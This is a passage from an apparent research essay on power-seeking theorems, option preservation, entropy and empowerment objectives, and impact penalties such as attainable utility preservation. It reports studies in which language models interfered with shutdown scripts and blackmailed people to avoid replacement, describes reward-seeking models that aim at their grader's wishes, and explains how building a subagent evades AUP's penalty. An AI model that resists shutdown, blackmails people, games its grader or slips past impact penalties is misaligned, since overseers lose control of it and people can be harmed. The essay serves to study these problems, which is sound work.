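The farther away a state is, the more patient the agent has to be for it to count towards n. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can stay in the state once it arrives. If it arrives on the 20th step, it makes about 1.35 discounted visits, which is enough for the proof. If it arrives on the 30th step, it makes only about 0.47, so the state doesn't count. At γ = 0.99, the agent makes about 75 discounted visits to the more distant state. As γ approaches 1, n approaches the number of states the agent can reach and return to.

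Some of this tendency comes from counting the shutdown reward only once, not from the number of options. Suppose there is only one state to stay in, the agent reaches it on the next step, rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The theorem guarantees only that staying on is better for at least half of the goals. But the agent would make ten discounted visits to that state and only one to shutdown, so shutdown is better only if its reward is more than ten times as high, which happens 5% of the time. If the agent received the shutdown reward at every step it was off, as at Turner and colleagues' fork, the split would be even. The assumption that rewards are never negative matters for the same reason, because an agent that expects only penalties would do best to shut down.

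### Keeping the goals open or choosing one

The training data are consistent with many goals, but Krakovna and Kramar's agent ends up with one of them, including definite preferences about states it has never seen. The evidence doesn't require such a large commitment, so the agent is not a least-commitment learner. The inequality would apply to a learner that kept the whole set of goals. That learner would have a reason to preserve options only if it expected to learn more about its goal.

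A learner could also apply Bennett's rule to goals and adopt the one that restricts outcomes least. Suppose a goal divides ten unseen end states, one of which is being off, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If one state is picked at random to be acceptable, there is a 10% chance that it is being off. If nine are picked, the chance that they include being off is 90%. Under the weakest goal, all ten are acceptable, so an agent with that goal would gain nothing by resisting shutdown and would comply if resisting had even a slight disadvantage.

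Whether an uncommitted learner preserves options therefore depends on where it avoids commitment. It has a reason to preserve them if it keeps several demanding goals open and expects to find out which is right, but it has less need of them if it adopts one undemanding goal. An undemanding goal doesn't guarantee safety, though, because if every unseen outcome satisfies it, harmful ones such as a broken vase do too.

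Real training probably does not resemble a random draw. If it did, the CoinRun agent could have acquired almost any preference about levels with the coin in a new place. Most of the reward functions that fit its training would give it no reason to run to the end of such a level, yet it ran there anyway. This behaviour fits much better with the simpler prediction that agents come to favour things that regularly accompanied reward in training.

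One can reply that the theorem only has to predict what most compatible goals have in common, not where the agent will go. An agent that wants to reach the end of the level, for example, can't do so after shutting down. This defence is reasonable when the learned goal requires the agent to keep acting, but it relies on the kind of goal that training produces rather than on a count of all the compatible goals.

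The assumptions fit large language models even less well. A language model usually begins with training on a great deal of human text, and developers often penalise it during later reinforcement learning for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. The proof includes neither influence. It is also unclear whether such a model tries to maximise a single reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage that an agent may face whatever its goal. It cites Turner's own argument that reward is not what trained policies optimise, and applies the caution to the power-seeking theorems too.

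A theorem about behaviour can apply to an agent that acts as if it were maximising a reward function, even if the agent doesn't represent one internally. But we can nearly always find such a function after seeing what the agent did. To predict what it will do in a new situation, we need to know which functions were likely beforehand.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes how far a pattern of thinking leads to behaviour that training selects from how readily the network forms that pattern (the implicit prior). It compares this to Bayesian updating. All the goals in a training-compatible set produce the behaviour that training rewarded, so which of them the network learns depends on the prior. A reader commenting on the paper similarly objects that counting arguments are invalid unless they rest on facts about the prior of neural networks.

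### Varied training and general strategies

Training an agent in many different environments might narrow the set of compatible goals. Placing the coin randomly, for example, would separate it from the end of the level. But varied training may also affect which strategies the agent learns.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework measures the training pressures that act on a trait. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model tries to work out what its grader will reward and produce that, whatever the task.

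A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose developers can run 1,000 training episodes. If they divide them equally among ten environments, a skill useful in only one environment gets 100 episodes of practice, while a strategy that works everywhere gets 1,000. If they divide them equally among 100 environments, the specialised skill gets only ten episodes and the general strategy still gets 1,000.

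An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, produced a similar pattern. Reward-seeking reasoning could start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough. The boundary between runs where it dominated and runs where it didn't was nearly straight on log-log axes, so the diversity required grew roughly as a power of the reasoning's initial rarity.

Keeping options open might be another strategy that works across environments. An agent that saves its resources, avoids dead ends and keeps running will often do better than one that doesn't, whatever the task. If so, varied training would strengthen the habit. But this is an inference from the framework, and option preservation wouldn't be the only thing that generalises. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, a reader pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well too and isn't reward-seeking.

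Even if the inference is right, it doesn't show that least commitment is the cause. Varied training favours a general strategy because the strategy gets more practice. A model that has learned to look for its grader's wishes in every new task has applied a strong regularity from its training everywhere, which Mitchell's cautious learner would have declined to do.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one training run, that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to choose what the grader would reward. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, concludes that training can produce models that may act against their developers' intentions when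 they believe this will earn more reward.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a smaller attempt to repeat the finding, in which the effect did not appear. The study used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The two studies used different models and training, so the failure doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the effect isn't a general consequence of reinforcement learning. Neither study measured whether the models kept more options open.

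### Rewarding open futures directly

Designers can also build option preservation into an agent's objective. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent receives a bonus for varying its actions. At each step it collects

R(s) + α × (entropy of its choice of action in s)

where α sets how much the variety is worth compared with ordinary reward.

This method grew out of a least-commitment rule. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to infer people's goals from their behaviour, using the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers as a test. Many different goals can explain the same routes, so the researchers applied Jaynes's rule to the routes, taking the drivers' average use of features such as motorways and turns as the known facts. The entropy here represents the researchers' uncertainty about what a driver will do.

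Later algorithms such as soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, add entropy to the agent's own objective, partly to encourage exploration. The formula is the same, but it now measures the variety of behaviour that the agent is rewarded for, rather than an observer's uncertainty. This is the most direct connection between the two ideas, but a designer has to add it deliberately, because an agent can use Jaynes's rule to form beliefs without getting any bonus for acting unpredictably.

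Another objective, empowerment, rewards control over outcomes instead of variety in actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. An agent's empowerment in a state is the greatest possible mutual information between its next k actions and the state it ends up in. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after k steps.

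For the fork, the three measures give these results:

| State | POWER if γ = 0.9 | Highest average action entropy, in bits per step | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left spot | 0.59 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Lower right spot | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

An agent with no reward except an entropy bonus would choose the right-hand room, because in the left-hand room it has no choice about what to do after stepping up, which limits the variety of its actions. Empowerment is the same at the two lower spots, since from either one the agent can end up in either of two places. It doesn't reflect the agent's inability to stay in the upper left spot. Turner and colleagues likewise give cases in which POWER matches intuition better than empowerment does.

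Action entropy has a different fault, which is that it counts actions that have no effect. If the off state had ten buttons that did nothing, an agent could earn about 3.3 bits per step by pressing them at random, and would prefer being off to either room. The same problem arises with extra states in Thorstad's Dreamland. Useless buttons don't add to empowerment, because they all lead to the same state.

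Neither an entropy bonus nor empowerment makes the cleaning robot safe. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce the number of actions available to the robot, so an entropy bonus gives it no particular reason to avoid the vase. Empowerment can give it a reason, because while the vase is intact, the robot can either leave it whole or break it. But empowerment also rises if the robot picks up the master key. The robot would be protecting the vase to preserve its own control, and the same motive would give it a reason to acquire control that its owner hadn't offered.

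Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that the connection does not arise only from a designer's choice of bonus. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, updates its beliefs about which one it is in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could do this. Self-AIXI is a version that learns to predict its own future actions instead of searching through every plan. It uses a mixture of policies, giving more weight to those that have predicted its actions well.

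Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty to Self-AIXI's objective for the distance between the mixture and the optimal policy. They show that variational empowerment equals the mutual information between actions and outcomes minus this distance. As the agent learns, the distance shrinks towards zero. They conclude that a universal agent ends up maximising empowerment, and that it can therefore seek power for its own sake as well as to get reward. If two regions offered the same immediate reward, an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the one that gave it more control.

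The derivation doesn't support so strong a conclusion. When the distance reaches zero, variational empowerment equals the mutual information, but the mutual information itself may be small. If the optimal policy is to switch off, an agent that has learned it perfectly has a distance of zero, yet once it is off its actions influence nothing. Learning has made the estimate of its control exact without giving it more control. The preference for the region with more control does follow if the objective contains a separate bonus for empowerment, but then it comes from the designer's choice of objective. Hayashi and Takahashi present no experiments.

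Their account of curiosity still makes a sound point. An agent that values information has a reason to stay where it can gather more, and being switched off would prevent that. It preserves options in the world to reduce its uncertainty, so it doesn't keep its beliefs open for their own sake. The inequality provides the same link, since there too the agent preserves options because it expects to learn.

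### Tests on language models

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) tested whether language models avoid shutdown. They gave models a series of simple tasks on a computer and warned them that a script would shut the machine down before they finished. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the script to complete the tasks, even when told not to. The rate of interference reached 97% in some settings. It depended heavily on the prompt, including how clearly it told the model to allow the shutdown and whether it suggested that the model had a self to preserve.

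The cause of this behaviour is unclear. A model that disables the script may be preserving its options, or it may have been told both to finish the tasks and to permit the shutdown, and prioritised the wrong instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, found that models in similar cases stopped resisting when told explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority. This suggests that confusion about instructions caused the resistance in the cases they tested.

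In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed models in a fictional company, where the models found out that someone planned to replace them. Many tried to blackmail that person. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans, and found that either could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. They did not vary how the models had learned.

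None of these tests isolates a learning bias as the cause. A model's behaviour could come from stories about AI in its training text, reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing tasks, the wording of the prompt, or a general tendency to keep options open. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

Existing experiments come close to testing whether uncommitted learning leads to option preservation. Højmark and colleagues compared versions of one model after different amounts of training, which bears on how training changes motives, but they didn't vary how cautiously the model generalised. Bennett varied the rule for choosing between trained models, comparing selection by freedom with selection by validation. But his models only produced outputs in separate contexts, and no output affected what a model could do later.

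Researchers could test this directly by training agents on the same data with the same amount of computing, varying only whether the agents keep several goals open or settle on one. They would then give agents of equal ability a new choice between an irreversible action and one that leaves more possible, and vary whether the agents expect to learn anything before their next decision. If uncertainty about goals causes option preservation, the uncommitted agents should give up some reward to keep their options open when they expect to learn more, but not when they don't.

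## Impact regularizers and attainable utility preservation

An agent can preserve options without being uncertain about its goal if its designer rewards it for doing so. An impact regularizer is a penalty in an agent's objective for changing the world, or its own abilities, relative to a baseline. Here the designers are uncertain about the goal. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct the mistakes they notice. If a factory robot wrecks an expensive machine in the first round, the correction comes too late. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody yet knows which one that is.

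In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give a related reason for the penalty. A designer can usually say what a task requires, but can't list everything the agent should leave alone. Since people have already arranged most places to suit themselves, a penalty for changing things is a rough substitute for that list.

The agent's total reward then has the form

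R(s) − λ × d(s, b)

where R is the task reward, b is the baseline, d measures how far the state s deviates from it, and λ is the weight of the penalty. At γ = 0.9, the cleaning robot earned 9.0 by breaking the vase and 8.1 by unlocking the door. A total penalty of more than 0.9 for the vase would therefore change its route, as long as unlocking the door cost little. A penalty is also more flexible than a ban. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, but one that pays a penalty for each broken egg can, if the reward for the omelette is high enough.

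### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works well when only the agent changes the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that it can otherwise lead to what they call interference. In their simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent designed to keep the starting possibilities open takes the dish off the belt, although its task has nothing to do with sushi.

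The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to stop her. But this baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. After collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

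To prevent this, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that step. The agent receives the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it rescues it, and gains nothing by putting it back.

Comparing single steps misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing for several more steps.

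Rollouts still miss some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. The breakage then becomes the default outcome, so shutting the door doesn't cancel the penalty. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to shut the door, because the vase would have been safe if the agent had stayed at home.

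| Baseline | Takes the sushi off the belt | Puts the rescued vase back | Has a reason to shut the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | No |

Shutting the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to reach the shop, whereas keeping the vase whole is the purpose of the rescue. They suggest combining the inaction baseline with a task reward for every moment the vase is whole, so that the agent would lose reward by putting it back.

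Lindner and colleagues find three faults in this solution and regard offsetting as unsolved. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make other side effects worth causing. Second, many tasks have no end point. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

### Relative reachability

The deviation measure is a separate choice. Earlier methods penalised an agent for being unable to return to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking more.

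Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent has lost access to. Let reach(x, y) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, or 0 if it can't get there. (If chance is involved, they take the expected value.) Relative reachability is then

d(s, b) = average over all states y of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

Suppose a room contains three vases and we describe its state only by which vases are whole, so there are eight possible states. If we ignore delay by setting γ to 1, all eight are reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves four states reachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two leaves two states and a penalty of 0.75, and breaking all three leaves one state and a penalty of 0.875. Under the older measure, the penalty would be 1 in every case.

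A small test compared relative reachability with the older measure, which considers only whether the agent can return to the starting state. The agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a longer route pushed it sideways and left it movable. The sideways push also made the exact starting state unreachable, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. The older measure therefore penalized both routes equally, and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

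The measure counts states, so it depends on how the designer divides up the world, as Thorstad's Dreamland did. Krakovna and colleagues note that people care about some states much more than others and suggest learning weights from human feedback. The exact method is also impossible to use outside very small environments, because it compares every pair of states.

### Rewarding future tasks

The 2020 method begins with a reason for caring about lost states: someone may want the agent to do another task in the same place. If it breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in the vase later. Krakovna and colleagues add a reward in proportion to

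average over possible goals i of γ^nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach goal i from where it is. They treat every state as an equally likely goal.

On its own, this reward causes interference. They formally define an agent as having an incentive to interfere if the baseline policy is no longer its best policy once the task reward is removed. In their simplest example, the default action leads irreversibly from one state to another, as when a customer eats the sushi. The agent can keep both states reachable by preventing the change. At γ = 0.95, it will do so unless the goal that needs the second state is at least 20 times as likely as the goal that needs the first.

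Krakovna and colleagues correct this by also counting the steps, n′, that the task would take from the state the baseline policy would have reached. The goal then contributes γ raised to the larger of n and n′, instead of γⁿ. A task that would be impossible by default contributes nothing, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi. They prove that, in an environment without chance, this version never creates an incentive to interfere and gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The agent is neither rewarded nor penalized for being able to do more than it could by default, so a robot could take the master key without penalty.

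Random events complicate the proof. Suppose a person walking through the room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should accept the breakage on those occasions, but should not take it as a reason to break the vase on the others. This requires comparing the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened otherwise given the same random events, which is possible in a simulation but hard elsewhere.

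The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode in four small environments. The last one contains two boxes, and the agent can get them permanently stuck while collecting coins.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
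| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agent left about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to robot planning, using the expected cost of future tasks. In one example, a robot has to put block A in a red area. If the planner considers only this task, the robot puts block F in the blue area on the way, then has to move F again because the next task needs the blue area. If the planner also considers future tasks, the robot takes F straight to a white area. This plan has a slightly higher cost at first but a lower total cost.

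### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which serve only to measure how an action changes what the agent could achieve. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the attainable utility of auxiliary reward i if the agent takes action a now and then does as well as it can for that reward. Write ∅ for doing nothing for one step. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli define

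PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Because the penalty is divided by the scale, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change it. The scale is positive only if the auxiliary rewards are. The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the correct goal, and in the first experiments they were random.

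Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step the vase is whole, and another gives 1 for each step the robot holds the master key. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the robot breaks the vase now, it collects 1 from the vase reward for the current step and nothing afterwards. If it takes the key now, the key reward starts on the next step and is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19. If it does nothing now, it can still take the key one step later, which is worth 0.95 × 19 = 18.05.

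| Action | Auxiliary reward | Value of acting | Value of doing nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | Vase is whole | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| Take the key | Robot holds the key | 19 | 18.05 | 0.95 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is 20 times the penalty for taking the key. If these are the only two auxiliary rewards, the scale is 38.05, so the scaled penalties are about 0.50 and 0.025. The gap widens as γ increases. At γ = 0.99, the unscaled penalties are 99 and 0.99.

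The penalty for taking the key is small because the robot could have taken it later anyway. An optimal value already includes whatever the agent could soon pick up, so the penalty covers only the one-step delay. If the owner had been about to lock the key away for good, doing nothing would have had a value of 0 and the penalty for taking the key would have been 19.

### Does the penalty limit power?

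In the blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner argues that the penalty depends mainly on how much an action changes the agent's power. Part of this claim has been proved. With random auxiliary rewards, the average absolute change in attainable utility is at least as large as the change in average attainable utility, which is essentially a change in POWER. An action that greatly increases POWER therefore always brings a large penalty.

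The example of the key doesn't contradict this result, because POWER already includes options that the agent can reach quickly. A robot standing beside the key has almost as much POWER as one holding it, but the difference matters a lot to the caretaker who needs the key. AUP limits how much an agent changes what it could achieve. It doesn't directly limit how much the agent could achieve or how much of that it takes.

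The distance to a resource therefore matters. If the key is 30 steps away, every step towards it brings a small penalty, because the robot could have stood still. Before discounting and scaling, these penalties add up to about 14.9, compared with 0.95 for a robot that starts beside the key. Similarly, if a more capable agent could obtain money or computing power within a few steps whenever it chose, its attainable utilities would already reflect them, and the penalty for obtaining them would be small. This weakens AUP most for highly capable agents, whose power is the greatest concern.

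Longer rollouts don't solve the problem. Suppose we compare taking the key and then waiting ten steps with waiting eleven steps. The key is still there at the end, so the robot that only waited is just one step behind, and the difference is 1. Rollouts help only if the opportunity disappears while the agent waits.

Turner presented AUP in a 2022 thesis as a way to reduce an agent's impact, and said the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

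### Lost options or any change

AUP uses absolute differences, so it penalizes the agent for becoming either more or less able to achieve an auxiliary goal. Relative reachability penalizes only losses. If AUP did the same, the penalty for breaking the vase would still be 19, but there would be no penalty for taking the key.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli penalised gains in attainable utility as well as losses, to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that it will be switched off unless it hides. Hiding reduces none of its attainable utilities, because an agent that is off can achieve almost nothing. A penalty on losses alone therefore wouldn't discourage hiding, but a penalty on any change would.

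Penalizing absolute differences also discourages beneficial changes. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an agent that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job would have a reason not to use it. Similarly, once the shopping agent has opened the door, the vase will break on the next step if the agent does nothing. For the vase-preserving reward, doing nothing is worth 1 and shutting the door is worth 20, so shutting the door brings a penalty of 19. Combining the stepwise baseline with absolute differences therefore gives the agent a reason to let the vase break, whereas the baseline alone only failed to give it a reason to prevent the accident.

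### The gridworld tests

The first tests of AUP used five gridworlds, small environments in which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent had to reach a goal (or rescue a vase) without causing a particular side effect: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary rewards, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The relative reachability agent used one auxiliary reward for each state, with λ = 0.2. Most of the agents could simulate nine steps ahead perfectly.

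| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
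| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In the off-switch test, the episode ended after two steps unless the agent disabled the switch, and two steps were too few to reach the goal. To pass, the agent had to accept shutdown and give up its task. An agent penalised only for losses failed the test, for the reason already given.

AUP without rollouts failed for the same reason that the master key incurs little penalty. It compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary reward as well as possible, which usually means disabling the switch on the next step. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step for being on, staying on forever at γ = 0.95 is worth 20. Yet Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch immediately. The penalty is arguably zero, since an agent that waits one step can still stay on throughout.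 Rollouts fix this because the chance to disable the switch runs out while the simulated agent waits, so the comparison is between being on and being off.

This was the most encouraging result for anyone worried about power-seeking, since random auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agent accept shutdown. But the environment had only about 19 states, and the result depends on how the designer represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues found the same contrast in their own off-switch test. With an inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change didn't. The contrast disappeared in another environment, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Their agents with a starting-state baseline also left the switch alone, unlike the starting-state version of AUP in the table.

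The agent never finished when the weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could attain no auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled the scale, which left a net reward of 1 − λ.

### SafeLife

A harder test in 2020 used SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and a side-effect score measures how much it disturbs unrelated green cells. These environments have billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, and small disturbances can spread.

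In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single auxiliary reward, which they did not design to reflect anything people care about. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress each observation into one number, and used that number as the reward. They compared AUP with PPO, the standard algorithm they built on, trained without a penalty.

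| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent penalized for any difference from the starting grid caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

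Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary reward was enough because attainable utilities rise and fall together. An action that destroys a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. Adding more auxiliary rewards did not help. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, the agent earned a reward of 30.9 with one auxiliary reward and 0.2 with eight. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99, but also cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1. At a weight of 5, the agent stopped moving.

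These results are good evidence that AUP can reduce side effects in environments with far too many states to count. They provide much less evidence about power, because SafeLife has no off switch for the agent to disable and nobody for it to take control from. In 2021, Turner added that AUP may miss effects on the other side of the world because, unlike effects on nearby objects, they may not change what the agent could achieve.

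### Agents that build other agents

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier designed other impact measures, pointed out in the short post *Appendix* that an agent can often build a second agent without triggering the penalty, and that the second agent can then become very powerful.

His construction exploits the way the formula calculates attainable utility. The agent builds a helper and gives it a conditional program. If the agent starts to pursue the auxiliary reward, the helper assists or obstructs it just enough to keep the attainable reward the same as before. Otherwise, the helper does the agent's real task. Building the helper leaves every attainable utility unchanged, so it incurs no penalty. From then on, the agent does nothing, which always has zero penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the helper is free to act.

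Inaction rollouts close part of this loophole. They simulate a maker that does nothing, which is also what the real maker does, so the helper can't behave well in the simulation and differently in reality. But this makes the comparison work like an inaction baseline, and Armstrong found a loophole there too. In one of his gridworlds, an agent is penalized if it comes closer to a red button than it was at the start, because it could then press the button sooner. Its shortest route to the goal without a penalty takes 28 steps. A helper can go straight past the button in 9, because the formula measures the maker's access to the button, not the helper's, so building a helper is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 steps.

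The penalty could include the helper's abilities, but the formula would then need a definition of a helper, and Armstrong doubts that a good definition exists. For example, a robot programmed to always move straight ahead is hard to distinguish from a rolling boulder.

A penalty for losses works better in Armstrong's examples. If an agent can give its subagent legs only by giving up its own, it loses access to the button and is penalized. Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine AUP, which is meant to limit power, more than relative reachability, which is meant to keep states accessible. But penalizing only losses let agents disable the off switch.

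One reply is that agents in present tests can't build anything of the kind, and Turner was optimistic that AUP would solve much of the side-effect problem for AI below human level. This reasonably supports using AUP to avoid side effects such as broken vases, but it gives little reason to rely on AUP for protection against a system that can write and run programs, since such a system may not need to be superhuman to start another one.

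For more capable AI, Turner proposed using the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary reward, reasoning that agents usually gain power to achieve their own goals. Critics objected that this would no longer protect anything the task reward ignores, such as a vase. An experiment in SafeLife by Turner and colleagues supports this objection, since an agent trained this way caused about as many side effects as PPO did without a penalty.

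### What a fixed penalty can't settle

Lindner and colleagues question whether doing nothing is a sensible standard. For a cleaning robot it usually is, but a driver who does nothing on a motorway will crash. With a stepwise baseline, the crash is the default at every moment, so an agent driving the car could spill coffee over the seats without a penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too. AUP would also penalize the agent at every step for not crashing.

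Krakovna and colleagues answer that a baseline only has to represent what happens by default, so that the agent isn't held responsible for outcomes it did not cause. Turner thinks the problem with the car comes from the choice of rollout policy, not from the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but add that a default that doesn't depend on the task can be hard to define. Either way, someone has to specify the default, and for a task that needs continuous control, that may take as much expert knowledge as listing the side effects.

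Impact penalties also run into trouble where small causes have large effects. If every movement of the agent slightly alters next month's weather, then every action leads to a very different state than inaction would have. A heavily weighted penalty then keeps the agent from acting at all, while a lightly weighted one lets it act but no longer distinguishes an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can foresee more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories, since the chance of rain next month may be the same whether or not the agent moves.

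They also argue that the size of an impact is a poor guide to how bad it is. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. No weight on the penalty corrects this, because raising it eventually makes the system shut down the plant.

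AUP partly addresses this problem because its penalty depends on changes in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, not on mass. Toxic waste that would interfere with many of these goals brings a larger penalty. But waste that poisons a river far away may not affect anything the agent could achieve. Adding an auxiliary reward for clean rivers would require the designer to know in advance that rivers matter, and the penalty was meant to spare designers from listing what matters.

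The last difficulty is choosing the weight. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful weights may be very narrow. A designer who lowers the weight in steps could go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically while the agent is working. They also replace AUP's auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller AI models or any other method that gives an action a number. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action such as doing nothing, the penalty is

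Δ(s, a) = |q₁(s, a) − q₁(s, a₀)| + … + |qₙ(s, a) − qₙ(s, a₀)|

The agent chooses the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each step, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

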